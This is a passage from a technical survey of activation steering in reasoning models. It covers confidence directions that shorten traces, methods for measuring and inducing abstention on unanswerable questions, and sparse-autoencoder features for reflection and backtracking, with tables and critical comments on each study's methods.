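Text that sounds confident might also make a model stop. To compare confident text with steering, Cheng and colleagues took proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word. They replaced the proposal with a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", added such a sentence after the proposal, or steered at the proposal's last token. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of continuations that ended the trace within 128 tokens. The change in the probability of a backtracking word is in parentheses.

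| Intervention | Olmo 3 32B Think | Qwen3 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | +3.0 (+1.0) | +6.6 (+0.9) | +15.2 (−6.2) |
| Add a neutral sentence | +6.2 (+6.3) | +18.2 (−3.4) | +23.8 (−10.8) |
| Add a confident sentence | +15.9 (−2.7) | +27.3 (−13.9) | +44.2 (−31.0) |
| Steer at one token, α = 1 | +10.5 (−47.9) | +15.6 (−70.3) | +26.2 (−70.8) |

Steering removed most backtracking words, but most traces continued, since a model can recheck its work without writing "Wait" or can write "Wait" a sentence later. Adding a confident sentence ended more traces than steering did. Part of that effect comes from repeating the answer, because the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" worked about as well as steering in two models. Models often write several proposed answers in a row just before they stop, so adding another may make stopping more likely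 whatever its tone.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to make models continue after a final proposal. In Qwen3 32B, steering with α = −1 lowered the share of traces that ended within 256 tokens by 27.8 points. Replacing the proposal with a hedged sentence lowered it by 15.8 points, and adding a hedged sentence lowered it by 4.6 points. They conclude that steering is more reliable than changing the text. Their results support this for making a model continue, but adding a confident sentence worked better than steering for making it stop.

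### Steering for the rest of a trace

Steering at every token after a mid-trace proposal had larger effects. At each model's best strength, steering towards confidence removed 1,323 tokens and 4.2 further proposals on average, while steering away from it added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points in either direction.

Some harm may not show up in accuracy, because most traces never change their answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore examined wrong proposals on questions where another trace had reached the correct answer. Without steering, the models corrected the answer in 16 to 17% of continuations. Steering towards confidence lowered this to 11% in Olmo, 15% in Qwen3 and 14% in the distilled model. They also examined correct proposals on questions where another trace had ended wrong. The same steering reduced changes to a wrong answer from 7% to 4% in Olmo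 and from 9% to 6% in the distilled model, but made no difference in Qwen3. More confidence thus makes a model more likely to keep its current answer, whether it is right or wrong.

In practice, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be, so the researchers also steered with α = 0.1, either from the first token or after 5,000 tokens. In the table, length and average accuracy cover all five test sets.

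| Model | Steering starts | Length | Average accuracy | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | At once | −15.2% | −2.3 points | 80.8 → 75.8 |
| | After 5,000 tokens | −7.1% | −0.7 | 80.8 → 79.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | At once | −8.4% | −0.4 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| | After 5,000 tokens | −3.0% | +0.4 | 71.7 → 70.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | At once | −20.0% | −1.2 | 63.3 → 60.8 |
| | After 5,000 tokens | −10.4% | −0.7 | 63.3 → 58.3 |

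The delay recovers most of Olmo's loss but loses about half the savings. Cheng and colleagues suspect that early confidence makes the model skip checks on steps that the rest of the solution depends on. The AIME scores are too noisy to confirm this. Olmo's five-point drop is six of 120 attempts, with a 95% interval from −13.3 to +2.5 points. The distilled model also scored lower with the delay than without it. Olmo's average loss over the five sets is clearer, with an interval from −4.3 to −0.5.

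Delaying the steering saves fewer tokens, partly because of easy questions. Most GSM8K traces end before 5,000 tokens, so with a delay the method never steers them, although steering from the start shortened them by around a fifth or more with little change in accuracy.

### Confidence in unsteered traces

To see whether the direction matters without intervention, Cheng and colleagues measured how far the hidden state at each proposal lies along it. The table shows rank correlations between this measurement and whether the proposal was the last one. The highest possible correlation is 0.87.

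| Model | Confidence direction | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.00 | 0.22 |

In Olmo and Qwen3, the direction predicts stopping better than the model's stated confidence does. The difference is largest in traces with wrong answers, where stated confidence has almost no correlation with stopping, but the direction has correlations of 0.36 and 0.58.

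Unlike the distilled model, Olmo and Qwen3 were trained with reinforcement learning, so Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether this training strengthens the link between confidence and stopping. One distilled model is not enough evidence to attribute the difference to training. Even in that model, the value along the direction correlates at −0.46 with the probability of a backtracking word. Its value may have been especially high at proposals where the model continued without such a word, for example by restating its result.

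The model can also stop reasoning without high confidence. Some unsteered traces end with the model writing that it has spent a lot of time on the problem and will go with its current answer.

### Stated confidence, hedging and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model might give a dose of "50 mg" and, if asked, rate its confidence at 3 out of 9. It might hedge but still give a dose, writing "probably about 50 mg". Or it might abstain, giving no dose and asking for the weight.

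Confidence, hedging and abstention each need their own measure. Stated confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. Hedging should be more common in wrong answers than in right ones. For abstention, researchers need to know how often the model declines unanswerable questions and how often it wrongly declines answerable ones. They need the second rate because a model that refuses everything also declines 100% of the unanswerable questions.

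Cheng and colleagues measured how far steering moves stated confidence, but not whether the steered confidence matches accuracy. It generally can't, because the model has already written its answer when it states its confidence. In the distilled model, negative steering lowered stated confidence by 5.2 points on a 0-to-9 scale without changing the answers, which would leave a previously well-calibrated model badly underconfident.

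The same direction also affects hedging. In one GSM8K problem about the cost of a lunch, the distilled model normally writes that it is confident in its answer of $155, which is correct, and stops. When steered away from confidence, it writes that it thinks the answer is $155, rereads the problem, and starts to reconsider unnecessarily. Cheng and colleagues show such changes in a few examples but do not count how often they occur in right and wrong answers. Venhoff and colleagues counted more sentences expressing uncertainty when they steered with their uncertainty vector, but did not report accuracy.

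### Directions built from words of doubt

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, built directions for uncertainty from words instead of traces. They sorted words of doubt and certainty into four groups: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They then found the direction in an earlier layer that raises each word's logit.

To do this, they estimated how changes in that layer affect the last one. If J is the average matrix of these effects, then a small change Δh moves the last hidden state by about JΔh. Let e be the vector that the model uses to compute the word's logit from the last hidden state. Leaving aside a rescaling, the logit changes by

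e · (JΔh) = (Jᵀe) · Δh

so Jᵀe is the direction that raises it fastest. The researchers averaged these directions for the doubt words in each group, subtracted the average for the certainty words, and adjusted the four results to be perpendicular.

Steering along these directions can make a model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. Braun and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions capture representations that shape behavior. But they chose the directions to promote words of doubt, so steering along them should produce more such words even if the model doesn't normally use the directions to represent uncertainty. Losing confidence on simple questions would also make calibration worse if the model still answers them correctly.

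The directions may be more useful for detecting uncertainty than for steering it. Braun and colleagues combine a trace's final position along these directions with the average entropy of the next-token probabilities during the trace. Across three reasoning models and four test sets, this score identified unreliable answers better than established methods did, including in comparisons that control for trace length. The score can rank answers by risk, but it is not a probability and would need rescaling to show how often they are right.

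### What reasoning training does to abstention

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were made from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information.

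Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 thinking tokens increased accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve abstention, which stayed about the same on one set of word problems and fell on another. The distilled model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The researchers also tested Tülu 3 using its public checkpoints from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses mostly improved abstention, but reinforcement learning with checkable answers then reduced it. On questions with missing context, however, abstention already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

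A reward for correct answers gives a plausible reason for the drop. Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, guessing is worth p on average and abstaining is worth nothing, so training always favors a guess. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, answering has a positive expected value only when

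p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Even without any reward, distilled models can also learn to guess instead of abstaining if the traces they learn from almost always end in an answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models were generally precise, meaning that most of their abstentions were on questions that called for abstaining. The reasoning models' decline in abstention therefore doesn't seem to be a trade-off for fewer wrongful refusals, and a score that combines precision with the rate of abstention fell too. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved the rate with little loss of precision. The benchmark doesn't measure calibration because it scores whole responses, not stated probabilities.

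Its definition of abstention includes answers that express uncertainty or add caveats, so the results partly measure hedging. The language model that judged the responses was correct on 88% of a hand-labeled sample. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the drop may differ in newer ones.

By default, the judge evaluated only the final response. When it also evaluated the traces, it found more expressions of uncertainty, although the final answers were still definite. Precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Expressions of uncertainty in a trace are therefore a poor sign that a question is unanswerable, because they also appear on answerable questions.

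### Unanswerable problems recognized during the trace

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied abstention inside the reasoning trace. They gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and told them to answer "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. In one problem, the models had to evaluate an expression containing the symbol ⊗ without being given a definition of the operation.

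R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained correctly on only 16.9% of these problems. It invented an answer for 27.8%, usually by assuming the missing information, and failed to finish within the token limit on the other 55.3%. In one unfinished trace, on the ⊗ problem, the model raises the possibility that information is missing, then goes back to guessing what the operation could be.

Liu and colleagues interrupted these failed traces and asked for an answer. In more than half of the unfinished traces, the model correctly abstained at least once when interrupted. It could also often explain what was missing. Probes on the hidden states distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the trace progressed, with accuracy mostly above 80% by the end.

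The researchers used such a probe to decide when to intervene. When it indicated that a problem was unanswerable, they inserted an instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if the reasoning depended on missing information. They also allowed the trace to end early. The table shows results in percent with and without this method on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
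|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points, so the method rarely replaced a correct answer with a refusal. The drop is only an indirect measure of wrongful refusals, because refusing a problem the model would have got wrong doesn't lower accuracy.

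Both parts of the intervention increase abstention. In the Llama model, abstention rose to 43.3% with the instruction alone and to 26.1% with early stopping alone. The full method also made the Llama model and two others more confident when they wrote "I don't know". The researchers did not compare that confidence with how often abstaining was correct, so the increase isn't evidence of better calibration.

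### Steering towards abstention

Liu and colleagues changed the text of the trace. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, steered Qwen3-4B with vectors while its thinking mode was on. They built one direction for each of three reasons to abstain, using pairs of questions that differ in a single phrase:

| Reason | Should abstain | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
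| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harmful request | How to pick the lock on a front door | How to draft a weekly meal plan |

Each direction is a difference of means over 64 such pairs, scaled to length 1. Adding it in some middle layers made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about invented things. Abstention could not increase on harmful requests because the model already refused all of them. The model also wrongly refused more often for all three kinds of question. Subtracting the direction made the model abstain less often where it should abstain. Random vectors had no such effect, and directions from unmatched sets of questions had a weaker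 one.

Each direction also affected the other two kinds of abstention, so the directions seem to share a component. This component may represent refusal in general, which would explain why adding it also makes the model refuse answerable questions. The experiment measures both rates of abstention but not calibration.

Researchers who choose a vector only by how strongly it produces refusals could miss this drawback. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) selects the direction that most promotes the first token of "unanswerable". A direction could score well on that test by making a model refuse everything.

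Itai and colleagues found nearly the same pattern across layers with thinking on and off. The correlations averaged 0.94 for needed abstention and 0.93 for wrongful refusals. The vector may therefore work without changing the reasoning much. None of these steering studies measures abstention inside the trace, for example by checking whether the model recognizes that a fact is missing and later answers anyway. Applying an abstention vector at the points where Liu and colleagues interrupted their models would show whether steering helps a model act on what it has recognized or just makes refusal more likely everywhere.

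*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives some evidence that an abstention vector can be selective, although it tests short factual answers and not reasoning traces. Steering three models towards "unknown" raised their abstention rate on uncertain errors by 18 to 44 percentage points, but by only 1 to 7 points on questions where abstaining is considered undesirable. The rate also rose by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors, so most of those remained.

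## Unsupervised searches with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express hidden states as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Researchers work out what each direction represents after training, whereas to build a difference-of-means vector they first have to name a behavior and label examples of it. An SAE might therefore find behaviors that nobody thought to label. It might also separate behaviors that averaged vectors mix together, such as backtracking and uncertainty.

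### How an SAE is trained

An SAE's encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of activations, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up directions in those amounts:

f = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

W, b, c and the directions d are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, and say that it fires when its activation is above zero. Training minimizes

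loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction ĥ, and the second penalizes large activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose that h = (3, 4) and λ = 0.1, and leave out b and c. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a perfect reconstruction requires activations of 3 and 4, so the penalty is 0.1 · 7 = 0.7. With the single direction (0.6, 0.8), it requires one activation of 5, so the penalty is 0.1 · 5 = 0.5. If many hidden states lie along (3, 4), training will favor the single direction. Patterns that recur often therefore tend to get their own features, whether or not anyone has named them.

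Some SAEs leave out the sparsity penalty and instead keep only the K largest activations. In both kinds, each feature is a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can add it during generation like any other steering vector.

### Features that fire near reasoning words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On average, about 85 features were active at a time, and the reconstructions captured 84.2% of the variance in the hidden states.

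To decide which features to examine, the researchers compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems. From the words that were much more common in the traces, they picked ten that express doubt, reflection or a new idea, and ranked every feature by its link to them:

ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) · H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' average activations. "Near" covers the two tokens before a word and the three after it. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 0 if the feature responds to only one word and 1 if it responds equally to all ten.

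A feature with a share of 0.4% near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 percentage points if it responds equally to all ten words. If it responds equally to two of them, H is about 0.30 and the score falls to 0.07. If it responds to a single word, the score is −0.1. The ranking therefore excludes features that detect only one word, but it still depends on a list of words that people chose, so only the training of the SAE is unsupervised.

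Galichin and colleagues read through the 200 highest-ranked features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with one feature at a time:

h' = h + γ·f_max·d

Here f_max is the feature's highest activation in a sample of traces and γ = 2. On MATH-500, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4. The table shows some of the features they tested further. Accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the most common of four answers was right. The average length, in thousands of tokens, is in parentheses.

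| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0 (12.8) | 94.2 (4.2) | 53.0 (8.1) |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |

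On MATH-500, amplifying feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points and made traces about 5% longer, while amplifying feature 16778 raised accuracy by 0.8 points and made traces 20.5% longer. The paper reports the 2.2-point gain and the 20.5% increase together, although they come from different features. On AIME, the largest gain (13.4 points, or four problems) came from amplifying the uncertainty feature, which made traces slightly shorter. The results therefore don't show that longer reasoning produced the gains.

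Some of the gains are probably also due to luck. The researchers used MATH-500 both to choose promising features and to report results. On AIME, the best of seven features tested on 30 problems will look good partly by chance.

### Choosing features by their effect

A feature that fires near "wait" may only detect the word itself. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at the hidden states before the word. They trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn one set of features for two models, on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They then estimated how much each feature raises or lowers the probability of "wait", and found a small set of features that matter for that probability.

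Troitskii and colleagues found that intervening on these features produced different reasoning patterns, including starting over, recalling prior knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. A vector averaged over every "wait" would mix these patterns, so this result is some evidence that an SAE-like method can separate behaviors that keywords can't.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, also chose features by their effect on the output. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B and looked for features that control five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method, and trying out a hypothesis. Their selection has two stages:

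1. They multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, which estimates how much the feature promotes each token. They keep a feature if at least two of its ten most promoted tokens are keywords for a strategy. This removes over 99% of the features.
2. They steer with each remaining feature on 50 past AIME responses, for 512 tokens at a time. GPT-4o judges whether the steered text shows the strategy more clearly than unsteered text does. The feature with the highest success rate becomes the steering vector for that strategy.

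The researchers also used ReasonScore, which favors features that fire near reasoning words, to pick as many features as their first stage had kept. They then tested how many features in each group could control at least one of the five strategies. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 61% of the first-stage features, chosen by their effect on logits, could do so, compared with 33% of those chosen by ReasonScore. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%.

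### Features of whole steps

The SAEs above process one token at a time, but a reflection usually takes several sentences. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces RISE, a method that trains SAEs on whole steps. Like SEAL, RISE represents each step by the hidden state at a blank line. The main SAE has 2,048 features and was trained on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to 500 MATH problems.

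To interpret the features, the researchers had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and recorded which features were most active for each label. On a two-dimensional map of the features' directions, those for reflection and backtracking formed compact groups, while those for other steps were scattered. Reflection and backtracking overlapped considerably but were much easier to distinguish from the other steps. The separation was generally clearer in later layers.

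For steering, the researchers discarded features that were strongly active for more than one behavior and averaged the remaining reflection features into one vector w of length 1. At the end of each step, they then scaled the hidden state's component along w, as Zhu and colleagues did with their reflection vector:

h' = h + α(h·w)w

The table shows the average number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 problems.

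| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The effect grows steadily with α, so the direction steers reflection. At α = −1, the rule completely removes the component along w, yet 81% of the reflection steps remain. Most reflection therefore doesn't seem to depend on this one direction, at least at the final layer and the step boundaries where the researchers removed it. Other features that the average doesn't capture could contribute to reflection.

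The same features also worked on other subjects. On GPQA Diamond, steering in one direction raised the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 62.8 and backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3. Steering in the other direction lowered them to 45.4 and 6.5. Results on KnowLogic's logic questions were similar.

Zhang and colleagues also used the SAE to look for confidence, a behavior that is hard to define in words. They searched for the combination of features that most reduces the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Steering with this combination cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, and the model solved one fewer of the 30 problems. They also learned a separate mix of the three strongest confidence features for each question. They report that this raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points and used 13.69% fewer tokens.

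They present confidence as a newly discovered behavior, but they decided in advance to look for low entropy and optimized the vector to produce it. The SAE provided candidate directions for a concept that people had already chosen. The result does agree with that of Cheng and colleagues, who asked models for their confidence and found that moving a model towards confidence makes it backtrack less.

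### Small taxonomies of sentences

A taxonomy of everything a model does in its traces needs fewer, broader features. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features, at most three of which can be active for a given sentence. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence, so the SAE in effect sorts sentences into groups. For each of nine reasoning models, they used about 430,000 sentences from traces on MMLU-Pro questions and tried six layers and ten SAE sizes.

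For each feature, OpenAI's o4-mini read 100 of the sentences that activated it most and 100 random sentences from the same group, then wrote a title and a description. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the resulting taxonomy in three ways:

- For consistency, it had to tell from the description whether a sentence belongs to a category. The score is the average F1, which combines how many of its positive answers were right with how many members it found.
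- For completeness, it rated from 0 to 10 how well sentences fit the category they had been put in.
- For independence, it rated how similar every two categories are. The score is the share of pairs with a similarity below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The average of the three rose with the number of categories and began to level off at around 10 to 20. The researchers selected taxonomies of 5 to 15 categories for individual models. These include "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results", which a search for words like "wait" would miss.

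The scores show that a language model can describe the groups and tell them apart, but a description can score well by listing typical wording. o4-mini was instructed to provide common words and phrases. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings, at 0.45 to 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement.

In another check, a person wrote titles and descriptions for the 15 categories of the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model without seeing o4-mini's. Eight matched fully, six partly and one not at all. Where they differed, the person tended to describe the subject, with titles such as "Calculate physical properties", while o4-mini described a mental operation, such as "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider o4-mini's kind of label more useful because it describes the sentence's function. But the person's labels may mean that some features partly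 sort sentences by topic, since an average over all the tokens of a sentence also includes information about its topic.

A taxonomy should also not depend on the random seed used to initialize the SAE, but large SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. Venhoff and colleagues retrained one 15-feature SAE five times on layer 16 of the same Open-Reasoner-Zero model. For every two runs, they paired the features and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity was above 0.7. On average, 93.3% of features matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

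That is much better than for large SAEs, but the threshold may be too low. In an appendix, the researchers report that the directions within a single SAE usually had cosines near 1 with each other, so they measured independence with a language model instead. If two unrelated features can have a cosine above 0.7, a match is weak evidence that the second run found the same category. The average cosine between features that were not paired with each other would show how strict the threshold is.

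These categories could be stable and clearly described without mattering to the model's reasoning, so Venhoff and colleagues tested whether they matter by using the taxonomies to steer base models.

### Do the features detect reasoning or words?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the sparsity penalty itself favors words over reasoning. A word like "wait" looks much the same each time, while the reasoning around it differs from problem to problem. Suppose the hidden states of reflective passages have a fixed component of size 1 for the word and a component for the reasoning that also has a typical length of 1 but is spread over 100 directions. The reasoning component is then usually around 0.1 in each direction.

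If the SAE has exactly one feature for each direction, minimizing the loss shrinks every number by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, the word's component falls from 1 to 0.8, but most of the other 100 numbers become zero. By the paper's theorem, at most 5.4% of the reasoning component's squared length remains on average.

The theorem assumes that the SAE's directions are fixed, but a real SAE can learn a new direction for any combination that recurs. Zhang and colleagues prove a more optimistic theorem, that an SAE recovers the true directions of reasoning behaviors if each behavior has its own direction and only a few are active at once. Which theorem applies depends on whether behaviors like reflection are single directions, and neither proof can determine this.

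Ma and colleagues therefore tested actual features. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They found the words and short phrases that activate each feature most, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. The effect size is

d = (mean activation with the words − mean activation without them) / standard deviation

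If a feature averages 2.0 with the words and 1.2 without, and the standard deviation is 1, then d = 0.8, which counts as a large effect. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and used the largest effect for each feature. The table shows the percentage of features in each class for some of the combinations. The reasoning traces are for mathematics problems from s1K, except in the last row, which uses questions on general subjects.

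| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |

Across all combinations, between 45 and 90% of features responded at least weakly to the inserted words. These percentages would be lower without the small effects. In the only reasoning model in the table, a quarter to nearly half of the features showed a large effect.

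A feature that responds to certain words may also detect something beyond them. Reasoning models usually recheck their work after "Wait", so a feature that prepares the model to recheck might fire on that word even in a text about gardening.

Ma and colleagues then searched for counterexamples to 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, wrote ordinary text meant to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning traces so that they would not. The ordinary text had to reach more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning traces, and the paraphrase had to stay below 5% of it. Gemini could try up to ten times. It classified none of the features as genuine reasoning features, and rejected 236 with high confidence. Many of them activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

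It is striking that none of the 248 features passed, but the test is very strict. A feature has to survive ten rounds of attack by a strong language model, and many features for well-understood concepts might also fail. Running the same search on those features would show how specific the result is to reasoning.

These tests most weaken claims based on when a feature fires. Galichin and colleagues interpret their 46 features as uncertainty, exploration and reflection partly because of when they fire. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B but ranked its features differently, so they may not have tested those 46. However, ReasonScore selects features because they fire near particular words, so those features are probably at least as sensitive to words as the ones Ma and colleagues tested.

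The steering results are still valid measurements of what the models did. But amplifying a feature that only represents "wait" could also make a model recheck more, because the model continues from the word after writing it. The number of reflection steps in RISE can therefore rise and fall with α even if the vector represents the opening words of a reflection rather than the checking itself.

The tests also do not show whether reasoning is spread across many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test the sentence-level taxonomies. Averaging over a sentence reduces the influence of any single word, but a category could still depend on stock phrases.

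In a small steering trial on Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues took three of the top-ranked features that distinguish reasoning text from web text and amplified each one separately to twice its highest activation. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. Amplifying such features this strongly can evidently disrupt a model.

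### SAE steering against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers. Prompting worked best, and even simple baselines steered better than SAEs. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while a single 0 makes the score 0.

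In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that wrong labels caused much of the SAEs' poor performance. The original test used feature descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature that fires often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others gets the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches for each site and steered Gemma 2 9B with them, tuning the strength for each feature.

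With these labels, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. It still did worse than prompting, despite the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Choosing the 50 best matches also makes the task easier, because there may be no feature that closely matches the concept a user wants. As of May 2026, some SAE features are good steering vectors, but prompting remains the better way to introduce a topic.

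Jørgensen and Hansen also left out the one filter that predicts how well a feature steers, and performance hardly changed. Features that detect a topic like baseball apparently also tend to produce it. Fang and colleagues found a much weaker connection between detecting and producing reasoning strategies.

SAE features did better than instructions on those strategies. Fang and colleagues compared their method with three others on 200 AIME and 200 GPQA responses per model. Three language models voted on whether the steered text showed the intended strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. The table shows how often the vote favored the steered text, averaged over two models and five strategies.

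| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the logits of keywords | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting an instruction into the trace | 43% | 51% |
| Contrastive vector | 62% | 72% |
| SAE feature | 76% | 87% |

The advantage of SAE features over contrastive vectors varies a lot. For backtracking on AIME problems in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the SAE feature succeeded 69% of the time and the contrastive vector 67%. For verifying by another method, the figures were 76% and 48%. The SAE feature was also selected as the best of the first-stage candidates, judged in the same way as the final test, so some of its lead may come from that selection and not from a cleaner direction. The comparison would be fairer if the contrastive vector were selected similarly, for example from vectors for different layers or sets of examples.

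Fang and colleagues conclude from the first row that their features do more than promote keywords. In one example, when they raise the logit of "another", the model writes that it will check "m=another value" and continues as before, while the SAE feature makes it look for a different approach. But in their main experiments they steer at the last layer, where adding a vector only shifts each token's logit by a nearly fixed amount, as with Eisenstadt and colleagues' progress vector. Steering with the SAE feature is therefore also a form of logit boosting, with learned weights for the whole vocabulary instead of one boost for a few keywords. A test on Qwen3-8B provides better evidence for their conclusion, because features from layers after the 20th of 36 also controlled the strategies well, and the layers above them can respond to the change.

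The researchers also tested whether steering can correct wrong answers. After a model answered incorrectly, they inserted "wait" and steered it with a strategy that a trained classifier chose for the problem. R1-Distill-Llama-8B corrected 33% of its errors on MATH-500 this way, compared with 22% with contrastive vectors and 21% with "wait" alone. On AIME 2025, the corresponding figures were 6%, 2% and 1%. The paper calls the average gain over "wait" alone a 7% improvement in accuracy, but that is a share of the problems the model had got wrong. For a model that already solves 90% of problems, correcting 7% more of its errors would add 0.7 points to overall accuracy. The gain could be smaller, because in practice nobody knows which answers are wrong, and the same steering might make some right answers wrong.

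## Direct comparisons with forced words, decoding penalties and prompts

A program can add "Wait" to a trace, ban the word or end the thinking early without changing hidden states. Steering requires deeper access to the model, so to be worthwhile it should give higher accuracy at the same token use or save more tokens at the same accuracy. In the direct comparisons so far, steering's advantage is often small, and simpler controls do about as well on competition problems.

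### Forcing a model to continue or stop

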